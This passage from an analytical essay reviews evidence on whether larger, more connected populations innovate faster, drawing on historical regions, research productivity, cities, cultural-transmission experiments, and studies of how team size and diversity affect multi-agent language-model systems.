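Kremer's better evidence comes from comparing separate regions, because an outside cause that accelerated innovation everywhere would not by itself favour the larger ones. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, almost ending contact between them. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most people and should have progressed fastest.

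The table compares each region's population density around 1500, just after Columbus, with the predictions of Kremer's model. Kremer assumed that every region started at 0.03 people per square kilometre and chose the model's one free parameter to match the Old World, so only the predictions for the other regions test the model.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Prediction |
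|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers, stone tools with handles and several other things that mainland Australians had. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

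Kremer calculates that if population and technology were unrelated, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance once in 24 times, and all five once in 120. Those odds assume that nothing else useful for technology increases with land area. But a larger region may also have more kinds of plants, animals and metals, which would tend to produce the same order. The model also predicts a density for the Americas six times too low. Kremer suggests several reasons, including differences in land quality and his assumption that ideas spread instantly within each region.

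The comparison can't separate the effect of population size from the effect of contact. People in the Old World belonged to a larger population and could also learn from more people, directly or through intermediaries. Britain is more informative about contact. It fell behind the continent after the sea separated them around 5500 BC. Immigrants then brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Contact clearly helped Britain, but by bringing inventions that other people had already made. It could have done so even if it had no effect on how fast anyone invented new ones.

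### Research effort and research productivity

Direct figures for research spending and productivity exist for the last century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses such figures to examine whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. It defines research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth, research productivity would stay the same over time.

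Research productivity fell steeply. In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) started with the American economy as a whole. They estimated research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers that the money could hire. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose by a factor of 23, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, because economic productivity grew only somewhat more slowly at the end of the period than at the beginning.

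Several economists objected to national figures of this kind because new products might keep appearing, each with its own researchers. A growing workforce would then spread over more product lines, and the number of researchers working on any one line might not rise. Research productivity within each line could be constant even though the national average fell.

Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single lines of research. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year in research on seed yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Because these cases might be unusual, Bloom and colleagues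 also studied a broad sample of firms. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, by about 10% a year on average.

The blog Nintil cites a follow-up from 2020, by Böeing and Hünermund, as evidence that the trend is not limited to the United States.

Moore's law shows how exponential growth can continue while φ is below 1. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, even as research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, because the research workforce also grew exponentially. If additional researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), φ is about 0.8 at these rates.

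Each researcher achieved more in absolute terms. An 18-fold increase at 6.8% a year takes about 42 years. In that time chip density rose roughly three-million-fold, so each researcher at the end added over 100,000 times as much density per year as one at the start. Only the percentage gain per researcher fell. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

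Counting absolute gains instead of percentages makes less difference for the whole economy. If productivity rises by the same amount every year, as in the linear growth that Jones, López-Salido and Philippon favour, then 23 times the research effort still produces the same yearly gain.

These decades also brought cheap telephone calls, air travel and the internet, which made it easier for researchers to learn from one another. Output per researcher still fell, though it might have fallen more steeply without them. Contact among researchers may even have increased because research got harder. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Jones showing that inventors are older when they first patent and that research teams have grown. If each person can master only a small part of a field, people have to work together to cover the rest.

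### Larger and smaller cities

Cities make it possible to compare many populations at the same moment. In 2007 Bettencourt and colleagues estimated scaling exponents for a range of urban quantities, which Arbesman, Kleinberg and Strogatz (2008), in *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities*, list:

| Quantity | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| Petrol stations | 0.77 |
| Road surface | 0.83 |
| Total wages | 1.12 |
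| Economic output | 1.15 |
| Research establishments | 1.19 |
| Inventors | 1.25 |
| New patents | 1.27 |
| Private research employment | 1.34 |

With an exponent of 1.15, a city twice as large produces 2^1.15 = 2.22 times as much, or 11% more per head. With the exponent of 1.27 for patents, it produces 2.41 times as many patents, or about 21% more per head. Larger cities need less infrastructure per person, so the exponents for petrol stations and roads are below 1.

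When a city's size doubles, patents per inventor rise by only about 1% and patents per private research worker fall by about 5%, though differences this small may be estimation error. Larger cities seem to produce more patents per head because a larger share of their residents do research, while each researcher is about as productive as elsewhere. Contact among people could still contribute, for instance by drawing them into research, but these figures are not evidence that researchers in larger cities get more done by learning from each other.

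Arbesman and colleagues show how contact could produce exponents above 1. They model a city as a tree in which people form households, households form blocks, blocks form neighbourhoods, and so on up to the whole city. The social distance d between two people is the number of levels up to the smallest group that contains both.

Suppose that every group consists of two smaller ones. The output that one person gains from contacts at distance d is then the product of three factors:

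- the chance of knowing any given person at that distance, proportional to 2^(−αd)
- the number of people there, proportional to 2^d
- the value of each contact, proportional to 2^(βd).

The exponent α measures how quickly acquaintance declines with distance. If β is positive, distant contacts are more valuable, perhaps because they bring unfamiliar ideas.

Doubling the city's population adds one level to the tree, a new group of more distant people. If α is less than 1 + β, each level contributes more than the one below, and total output in a large city scales with population with an exponent of 2 + β − α. For example, if α is 0.8 and β is 0, each level adds 15% more than the last and the exponent is 1.2, close to the average of the exponents measured for quantities such as wages and patents. If α is greater than 1 + β, distant people contribute so little that output grows only in proportion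 to population.

The model shows that contact is a possible explanation, but it can match almost any exponent between 1 and 2 because nobody has measured α. An indirect estimate by Arbesman puts β close to zero. If that is right, an exponent above 1 requires α to be below 1, so the average resident's number of contacts must keep rising as the city grows. This can't continue indefinitely because people have limited time for contacts. Arbesman and colleagues suggest testing the model by checking whether social contact differs in the expected way between cities that produce more patents than their size predicts and cities that produce fewer.

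They also mention two rival explanations. Larger cities may have a more educated population, or more people passing through with different ways of thinking. Education is part of a wider problem with comparing cities, which is that people choose where to live. Imagine a city of one million with 100 inventors and a city of two million with 200. If seven inventors move from the smaller city to the larger one, the numbers become 93 and 207. The exponent rises from 1 to 1.15, even though there are still 300 inventors and nobody has become more inventive.

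The boundary drawn around a city can have the same effect. Suppose the larger city produces exactly twice as much as the smaller one, but 200,000 of its two million people live in suburbs outside the official limits and work inside them. If statisticians count output where people work and population where they live, the city appears to have 1.8 million people, and commuting alone raises the exponent to 1.18.

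The power law is also uncertain. Arbesman and colleagues show that output proportional to N log N, where N is the population, looks much like a power law with an exponent of 1.05, and they accept that the real data might follow a curve of this kind. The two curves would give similar results for cities of ordinary size but could diverge for much larger populations.

### Tools in isolated populations

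Small societies have few researchers or commuters to complicate the comparison, and many of their tools have survived or appear in written records. The best-known case is Tasmania. Its people fell behind the mainland after the sea rose, and archaeological finds show that they also lost the ability to make bone tools. In 2004 Henrich used his model of cultural transmission to argue that the Tasmanians lost such skills because isolation left them with too few people to learn from.

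In 2010 Kline and Boyd compared several Pacific island societies and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing and shellfishing tools, and more complicated ones. The sea separates these populations fairly clearly. But better fishing tools can also feed more people, so the larger populations may still be a result of the better tools rather than their cause.

Vaesen and colleagues disputed the whole hypothesis in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that the models depend on the unrealistic assumption that learners can find and copy the most skilled person. In their simulations, the link between population and complexity disappeared when people learned only from their parents, copied at random or followed the majority. They also cited several studies by Collard and colleagues that found no significant relationship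 between a society's population and the complexity of its tools.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answered that the original model already covered learning from parents. In it, average skill changes in each generation by

p[s(ε + ln N) − a]

where N is the number of people to learn from, a is the average loss in copying, s is the spread in how well people copy, and ε is a constant. The share p is how often learners copy the most skilled person instead of a parent. A lower p slows the change down but does not affect whether skill rises or falls, because that depends only on the part in brackets. Only when p is exactly zero does population stop mattering, and that is the case Vaesen and colleagues simulated.

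Field studies suggest that p is above zero. According to Henrich and colleagues, children first learn from their parents and later copy someone else if that person is more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. The reply is convincing on this point because its argument requires only a little such copying.

Population size also has only a modest effect in the equation, because it enters through its logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 people adds as much to the change in skill as going from one million to two million. Even if the population-size hypothesis were entirely correct, it would therefore give little support to the idea that innovation grows exponentially with the number of people in contact.

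The argument over the negative studies is harder to settle. Henrich and colleagues object that Collard's team counted the people in each society, whereas the theory concerns the number who share information. If neighbouring groups constantly learn from each other, one group's population is a poor measure of how many people its members can learn from. Henrich and colleagues say that Collard's team studied highly interconnected groups without measuring the connections.

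The criticism is fair, but it also weakens some of the evidence on their own side. When contact is unmeasured, a positive correlation with census population is no easier to interpret than a negative result. If any negative result can be attributed to hidden contact, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute with census figures. A proper test would need researchers to estimate contact before they look at the tools.

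Vaesen and colleagues also criticised Henrich's measure of complexity, which counted types of tools and the number of parts in each. Henrich and colleagues replied that Collard's studies used the same kind of measure, so rejecting it would mean rejecting those studies' negative findings too.

Tasmania is a single case, and Henrich and colleagues write that little in the theory depends on it. It is still the closest thing in this record to an experiment on contact, because the rising sea cut the Tasmanians off from everyone else without necessarily reducing their own numbers. But Henrich and colleagues note almost complete agreement that Tasmania's environment was also changing during the same period, so people may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. Historical records contain no comparison case with the same climate, land and population that stayed connected to the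 mainland.

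## Experiments on group size and contact among people

Tasmania has no comparison case, but researchers can create one in a laboratory by giving people the same task and varying how many others they can learn from. Most of these experiments test Henrich's prediction that skills improve when learners have more people to copy.

### Choosing whom to copy

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked 366 male students to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Nets earned more points, and therefore more money, but were harder to make. The students watched a demonstration of each tool and then had 15 trials. After every trial they could see how well the rest of their group had done and study one other member's design step by step.

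The larger groups were more likely to be making both tools at the end. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020) adds that tools were less likely to get worse in larger groups and more likely to improve. But only the simple arrowheads improved, while the nets stayed as good as the original. So large groups did better partly because they forgot less, which is different from innovating.

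Even this result is disputed. *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse. Because researchers disagree about the direction of the effect, the experiment is weak support on its own.

Muthukrishna and colleagues found a clearer advantage to learning from more people in 2014. They used chains of people in which each generation learned from the one before. In one experiment, untrained people learned to use image-editing software. Performance improved over ten generations when each person could learn from five predecessors, but not when each had only one. A second experiment began with trained experts at tying knots. Skill declined along the chains, but faster when each learner had only one predecessor.

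In the last generation of both experiments, even the least skilled of the five people who had five predecessors did better than the people who had one. The advantage was therefore not just that the best of five people usually beats one person.

These learners also knew how well each predecessor had scored and could choose to study any or all of them. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) points out that the learners mostly copied the most successful one. In the knot-tying experiment, they overwhelmingly watched only one person. Having five predecessors helped them find a good example, and they could ignore the other four.

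### Paper planes

*Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) found no such advantage. Caldwell and Millen asked 300 people to fold paper planes that would fly as far as possible, and paid them an extra ten pence per metre. The participants formed chains of ten, with ten chains for each of three group sizes. Each person spent five minutes watching one, two or three others and looking at finished planes, then five minutes folding.

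Flight distances increased significantly along the chains when people watched one or two others, but not when they watched three. However, a direct comparison found no significant difference in improvement between the three group sizes, and the low scores in the largest groups came mainly from a few generations near the end. The result therefore doesn't prove that watching a third person hindered improvement.

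Caldwell and Millen suspect that people in the largest groups ran out of time. To give everyone five minutes for folding, the experimenters had to replace one member of each of these groups every 100 seconds. A newcomer might watch someone fold a promising plane, but the experimenters would remove that plane soon after the newcomer started work.

Fay and colleagues removed this time pressure by allowing 90 seconds for each plane, however many there were. They ran chains of eight generations with 543 people in total. In a fourth condition, people worked alone and learned only from their own previous plane.

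| Source of examples | People | Chains | Change in flight distance, first to eighth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own previous plane | 31 | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One predecessor | 128 | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two predecessors | 128 | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four predecessors | 256 | 8 | −0.23 m |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. Each chain with four predecessors used 32 people and made no measurable progress, while a chain with one predecessor used eight people and gained over a metre. (The people who worked alone had more practice, since each of them folded eight planes and everyone else folded one.)

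The larger groups did have better material to learn from. Their planes varied more, and their best first-generation planes flew further. To find out why this didn't help, Fay and colleagues compared photographs of planes from successive generations. In every condition, people copied far-flying planes more closely than poor ones. But the more planes they had seen, the less closely they copied any of them.

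One explanation is that people can hold only about four pieces of information in mind at once, and a single plane already involves its shape, its flight distance and how to fold it. Fay and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. People who combine features of several planes will also produce one that looks less like any of the originals, and planes in the larger groups had more folds, which makes them harder to copy.

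Derex and Mesoudi object that this experiment doesn't test Henrich's model, because participants had to study every plane in random order, while the model assumes that learners choose whom to learn from. This is a good defence of the model, but it also limits what we can conclude from the model about contact in general. Outside the laboratory, learners have no ranked list of examples, and sorting good ones from bad takes time. Caldwell and Millen likewise note that one person can observe only a limited amount, even in a large population.

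The two sets of results are compatible if contact helps only when people can identify a good example and learn from it. A toolmaking experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) is consistent with this explanation, since groups accumulated more complex tools when they could easily acquire information from others. Some participants could see what other members had made but not how.

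### How full contact can stop innovation

Even when copying is easy, contact can reduce innovation by making everyone work on the same thing. Derex and Boyd (2016) showed this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, using a computer game in which 144 students in Montpellier developed a remedy for a virtual virus.

Each player started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time, which allows 56 remedies. Every remedy earned a score, and the students' pay depended on their total over 72 trials. Two of the 56 also unlocked a new ingredient, one A1 and the other B1. Remedies with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and remedies with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. The next step on either path required both A3 and B3, so a group that knew only one path could not get past A3 or B3.

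The students played in groups of six. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five players' remedies and scores after every trial. The partially connected groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 trials each player saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials and then returning to their own. Both kinds of group had the same number of people and trials, so only the pattern of contact differed.

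The scoring explains why full contact led to a dead end. The best remedies from the original ingredients were worth 48 points. A remedy with A1 received a bonus of 90% of that, about 43 points, on top of the value of its ingredients. Once one player had found A1, the others could earn more by copying it than by continuing to look for B1. Players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery in almost 70% of cases. With each further success on the A path, players would give up more points by going back to explore the B path.

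There were 12 groups of each kind:

| Ingredient discovered | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If the pattern of contact made no difference, a gap as large as seven to zero would appear less than 1% of the time.

The fully connected groups did better at first because each discovery reached all six players immediately. They produced their best remedy after 35 trials on average, and made no further progress in the second half of the game. The partially connected groups overtook them once the visits started.

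Isolation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all three pairs took the same path, so their visitors had nothing new to offer. Chance alone would produce about that many, because if each pair chose between the two paths at random, all three would choose the same one a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of 12. In the other two failed groups, the pairs began on different paths, but the visits came before both paths were complete. The less successful pairs switched to the better-scoring path, and the whole group got stuck on it, as the fully connected groups had.

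The result still depended on contact, because the visits brought the two paths together. The experiment compares two patterns of contact and has no condition in which the pairs stayed apart until the end. It is therefore evidence against constant contact among everyone, but it doesn't show that isolation is better than contact.

### How much contact is best

Derex and Boyd's result matches a 2007 simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, in which a network of agents all worked on the same problem. Each agent copied a neighbour who was doing better or, if no neighbour was, tried a small change to its own solution. Well-connected networks improved faster at first, but sparser ones found better solutions in the long run when the problem was complex. According to the summary in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, full connection was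 efficient for easier problems.

On a simple problem, small improvements lead to the best solution from any starting point, but on a complex one they can lead to a solution that is far from the best and that no small change improves. In a densely connected network, everyone can adopt the same second-rate solution before anyone has found a better one.

A 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts contradicted this prediction. Participants searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding position, and the better-connected groups did better even though the map had several peaks. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference in results to the task, because a player stuck on a low peak could jump to any other position in a single move. In their own game, a group on the A path would have had to give up points for many trials to catch up on the B path.

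This explanation is plausible, but Derex and Boyd built the dead end into their game by making progress impossible without both paths. Whether partial contact helps a real field depends on how often its advances require combining separate lines of work, which the experiment can't measure. Derex and Boyd add a second condition, that separate groups must invent things faster than inventions spread between them to stay different. If invention is slow, even occasional contact makes everyone alike.

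The game also left out the main danger of isolation, which is the loss of skills. Copying a remedy took a few clicks, so the small groups never lost a skill, whereas the knot-tying chains lost theirs quickly. Derex and Boyd think fragmentation would cause more losses outside the laboratory, and they expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* reports the same trade-off in simulations. Networks with separate clusters were better at combining existing inventions into valuable ones, but the new inventions spread less easily and were more likely to die out.

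Group size and contact can therefore have opposite effects. In the models that Derex and Mesoudi review, a larger population reliably helps because it loses fewer skills. More connections within the same population help up to a point, then hold it back by making people alike. Derex and Mesoudi also suggest that dense networks could suit skills that are hard to learn, while sparse ones could suit inventions that are easy to copy and judge.

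### When bars closed and borders shut

Experiments with groups of six are very different from real invention. Two historical events changed how much contact inventors and scientists had, for reasons that had little to do with their work.

In *Bar Talk*, the economist Michael Andrews studied how closing bars affected patenting. When American states banned alcohol in the early twentieth century, bars closed in the counties that still had them, while counties that were already dry had none to close. The formerly wet counties then produced 8 to 18% fewer patents a year than the consistently dry ones. The drop was smaller among women, who seldom went to saloons, which suggests that lost conversation caused it rather than some wider effect of the ban.

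The effect was largest in the first three years. Patenting then recovered as people found other ways to meet, though they met different people and began to patent in different fields. A county that patents 15% less for three years loses a little under half a year's worth of patents in total. The loss is real, but the rate of invention drops only temporarily, and its growth does not change permanently.

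The second event, the First World War, cut scientists off for longer. It split international science in two, and a boycott kept German and Austrian scientists out of many international bodies until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on research from their own side. After the split, the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

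The losses were twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Access to a few excellent results seems to have mattered most, much as the learners with five predecessors benefited mainly from the best one. Here, separation did measurable harm that outweighed any benefit from keeping two scientific traditions apart.

### Exponential growth or a one-time gain

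These studies are good evidence that contact can cause innovation, which comparisons of cities or islands can't establish. They provide much less evidence about how innovation grows, but they suggest diminishing returns to group size.

Suppose a learner copies the best of several people whose skill follows a bell curve. On average, the best of two is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four is 1.03, the best of eight is 1.42 and the best of 16 is 1.77. Each doubling of the group adds less than the one before. Adding separate lines of work has similarly diminishing returns. If Derex and Boyd had used five pairs instead of three, the chance of having at least one pair on each of the two paths would have risen from 75% to 94%, and more pairs could have added at most another six percentage points.

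A larger group might still pull further ahead over time, because each generation can choose among more people. But its skill would grow exponentially only if the gains became larger as skill rose.

Paper plane experiments can't show whether innovation grows exponentially, because the gains are too small to distinguish an exponential curve from a straight line. Chains with one predecessor gained an average of 1.21 metres over eight generations. If a chain started at 5 metres and gained that much, the distance halfway through would be 5.61 metres on a straight line and 5.57 on an exponential curve. The difference is about 3 centimetres, much less than the variation between one person's throws and the next.

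Running the same tasks for longer would not solve the problem, because growth in them has to level off eventually, whatever the pattern of contact. A sheet of paper can fly only so far, and the remedy game contained just 16 new ingredients. The ranking of the groups also depends on when the experiment ends. If Derex and Boyd had stopped their game after 36 trials, full contact would have looked like the better arrangement.

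## Experiments on the number of AI agents in a team

AI agents are easier to experiment on than people because researchers can start hundreds of teams with identical knowledge, give each the same budget and switch communication on or off. In most of these experiments, the team members are copies of one language model. Two copies can still answer the same question differently because such models generate text with some randomness.

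In a typical test, each copy first answers a question alone. It then reads some or all of the others' answers and may revise its own. Researchers call this step a debate, and it usually lasts two or three rounds. Finally the copies vote, and the most common answer counts as the team's. For example, five copies might start with the answers 12, 12, 15, 18 and 20 to a problem whose solution is 15. A vote before the debate would choose 12. During the debate, the copy that answered 15 may convince the others, or it may switch to 12 because two others gave that answer.

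### Effective team size

Thirty agents that always give the same answer provide no more evidence than one. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, who tend to think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, adapt a standard correction for such surveys. It gives the effective team size, the number of independent agents that would supply as much evidence as the actual team:

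N_eff = N/(1 + (N−1)ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ measures how strongly their answers agree. If the answers are independent, ρ is 0 and all N agents count. If they are always identical, ρ is 1 and the team counts as a single agent. Agreement may change as a team grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna write ρ as cN^(−β), where c and β are constants that they estimate for each kind of team. The formula becomes

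N_eff = N/(1 + c(N−1)N^(−β))

When β is 0, the effective team size cannot exceed 1/c (a "hard ceiling"). When β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but more slowly than the team (sublinear growth). When β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team once the team is large (linear growth).

The formula measures only redundancy. It doesn't allow ρ to be negative, so N agents never count as more than N. A team whose members each contributed a different part of a solution might achieve more than N separate agents could, but the formula wouldn't measure this gain. It therefore can't test whether interaction multiplies what agents achieve.

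Bertalanič and Fortuna gave teams of up to 30 agents one test of arithmetic word problems and two of difficult multiple-choice questions. They measured effective team size mainly by the variety of answers in each team. On the word problems, teams that debated had a c of 0.57 and a β of about 0. A team of 30 then has an effective size of 30/(1 + 0.57 × 29), or about 1.7, and adding more agents can't raise it above 1.8.

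In a second condition, each agent saw only its own earlier answer before revising. In a third, the placebo, agents read answers of the usual length to other questions. In both conditions, c was about 0.33 and β about 0.25, so thirty agents count as about 5.9, and three hundred would count as about 12. Debate had made the agents alike, much as full contact led Derex and Boyd's players down a single path.

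Agents agreed more when they had more contact with each other. On the word problems, agreement depended mainly on the number of other agents each agent read multiplied by the number of rounds, so reading four others once produced about as much agreement as reading one other four times.

Debate improved accuracy on the word problems from about 10% to 26%, but agents that reread only their own answers improved slightly more, to 28%. The benefit apparently came from looking at the problem again. Debate also used at least ten times as much input text per effective agent.

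Effective team size is low when agents all make the same mistake, but also when they all know the right answer. On the multiple-choice tests, copies of the main model mostly agreed before any debate, and thirty copies that never communicated had an effective team size of about 1.1. One stronger model answered 87% of one of these tests correctly on its own, and a team of five copies had an effective size of 1.02. The extra variety on the word problems consisted largely of different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna counted only whether each answer was right or wrong, they found a hard ceiling in every condition.

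The formula closely fits all 44 combinations of model, test and type of communication in the experiments. Simple declining curves are easy to fit, so predicting the results for larger teams is a better check of the formula. With c and β estimated from teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents, the formula predicted the effective size of teams of 7 to 30 agents with an average error of 5 to 12%.

Most of the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but a model of the same family with 32 billion parameters had even lower ceilings. Every question also had one right answer, and agreement on such questions may be a poor guide to what agents do on open problems, where many approaches could work.

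### The cost of coordination

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used stronger models and tasks that take many steps, such as searching the web or fixing software. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Every team had the same tools, instructions and total budget as the single agent. Members worked in isolation in the first kind of team, debated in the second, and were directed by a coordinator in the third. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct contact between members.

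| Tasks | Success of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best teams in financial analysis succeeded on 63% of tasks instead of 35%. Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Crafting in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the ingredients and makes the object, while teams split these steps among several agents and spent their budget on messages about them.

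Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the effect of using a team was close to zero, but contact between agents helped. Isolated teams succeeded on 37% of tasks and debating teams on 48%, while a single agent with the whole budget succeeded on 47%, so contact roughly made up for what teams lost by dividing the budget. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of contact, because the isolated teams had no vote and the system just joined their answers together. Even so, in financial analysis, isolated teams achieved most of the gain from using a team, with a success rate 57% higher than a single agent's.

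Contact between agents also takes time. Kim and colleagues counted turns, the steps in which an agent reasons and responds, and found that the total grows roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.724, so doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. Their formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7 that a single agent took. The average budget of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) would leave about 30 tokens for each of those 157 turns, enough for one sentence.

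Kim and colleagues conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents. The exact number is uncertain because their main experiments had no more than four agents, and teams of the same size differed widely in how many turns they took. In a separate test with up to nine agents, one model did best with seven. A larger budget would also raise the limit, since the limit comes from how much of the budget each turn uses rather than from the number of agents itself.

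They also report that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, because little is left to gain. The table fits this only loosely, since debating teams still gained a little on office work, where a single agent scores above the threshold. The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker when the analysis accounts for all 260 configurations coming from only six sets of tasks.

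### From eight agents to a thousand

Adding agents can also make a team worse when all of them are copies of a single model. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), teams of one to eight agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each agent read the whole conversation so far. As the number of agents grew, accuracy tended to rise and then fall with models of about 70 billion parameters, but it only fell with models of 7 or 8 billion.

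Larger teams also have longer conversations, and the length alone might confuse a model. Li and colleagues therefore added neutral filler to the shorter conversations until all were the same length. On abstract algebra, accuracy still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then dropped to 65% with eight. But each team answered only 17 questions, three times each. The rise was six more correct answers out of 51, and the drop was four fewer, so the position of the peak could easily be due to chance.

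In 2025 Qian and colleagues increased the team size much further, to more than a thousand agents. According to Li and colleagues, Qian's team arranged the agents in a network where each passed its work only to certain others, so no agent had to read everything. As the number of agents grew, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. The early part of such a curve is almost exponential, so testing only the smaller teams would have wrongly suggested exponential growth.

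One reason for levelling off may be that dividing work is easier than combining the results. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded over 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents, and gave larger teams more work so that no agent ran out. As teams grew, agents delegated more tasks and disputed more of each other's claims, but they did not merge results at the same pace. Activity also became concentrated in a small group of agents. Requiring agents to merge results when too many were waiting improved success, most of all where the backlog was worst. Part of the limit therefore comes from how a team is organised, and better organisation could raise it.

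### Mixing different models

Combining different models in a team also raises the limit. Teams that combined three models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments had a lower c, which raised the ceiling from 1.8 to 2.9 effective agents on the word problems and from 1.2 to between 1.8 and 1.9 on the other two tests. But β stayed at about 0, so there was still a ceiling. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that, of everything they tried, only mixing different models escapes the hard ceiling, but their figures support only the weaker claim that it raises the ceiling.

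Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measured what this does for accuracy. They built teams of 2 to 16 agents from three small models and varied both the models and the instructions. Some agents, for instance, had instructions to act as an expert mathematician and others as a careful logician. These are the results for teams that voted, averaged over seven tests:

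| Differences within the team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 65.5% |
| Instructions | 8 | 66.0% |
| Models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Both | 2 | 76.9% |

Two agents with different models and different prompts did slightly better than 16 identical agents. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents, and mixed teams at about eight. Genewein and colleagues had left open whether copies of one model could gain from having different prompts. In this experiment, such copies gained only half a percentage point, although different prompts helped much more when the models also differed.

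The figures for teams built from one model are averages over the three models, including the weakest. In this table, Yang and colleagues do not compare the mixed teams with the best single model, so someone who already knows which model is best might gain less from mixing.

Kim and colleagues found little benefit from mixing models when some were much weaker than others. In their web research tasks, mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger member. These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' if diversity helps mainly among models of similar ability, since a weak model may disagree with a strong one simply because it is wrong.

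### Ideas from AI teams and human teams

The most favourable evidence for AI teams comes from a test without fixed answers. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of language models with 341 ideas from human teams. The teams had three or six members and worked on six problems, including plastic waste, staff turnover and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say the word "sorry".

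GPT-4.1, one of the models in the experiment, first rewrote all the ideas in the same plain style, at about 100 words each. Five trained judges then rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. Hu and colleagues put both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations (d = 1.50). If the scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, the average AI idea would score higher than about 93% of the human ones.

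The whole advantage came from novelty, since the judges found the two groups' ideas about equally useful. The advantage held for all six problems and among the best ideas, which matter most for innovation. The threshold for the top 5% was 0.47 among AI ideas and 0.31 among human ideas. Comparing these thresholds, unlike comparing each group's single best idea, does not favour the group that produced more ideas.

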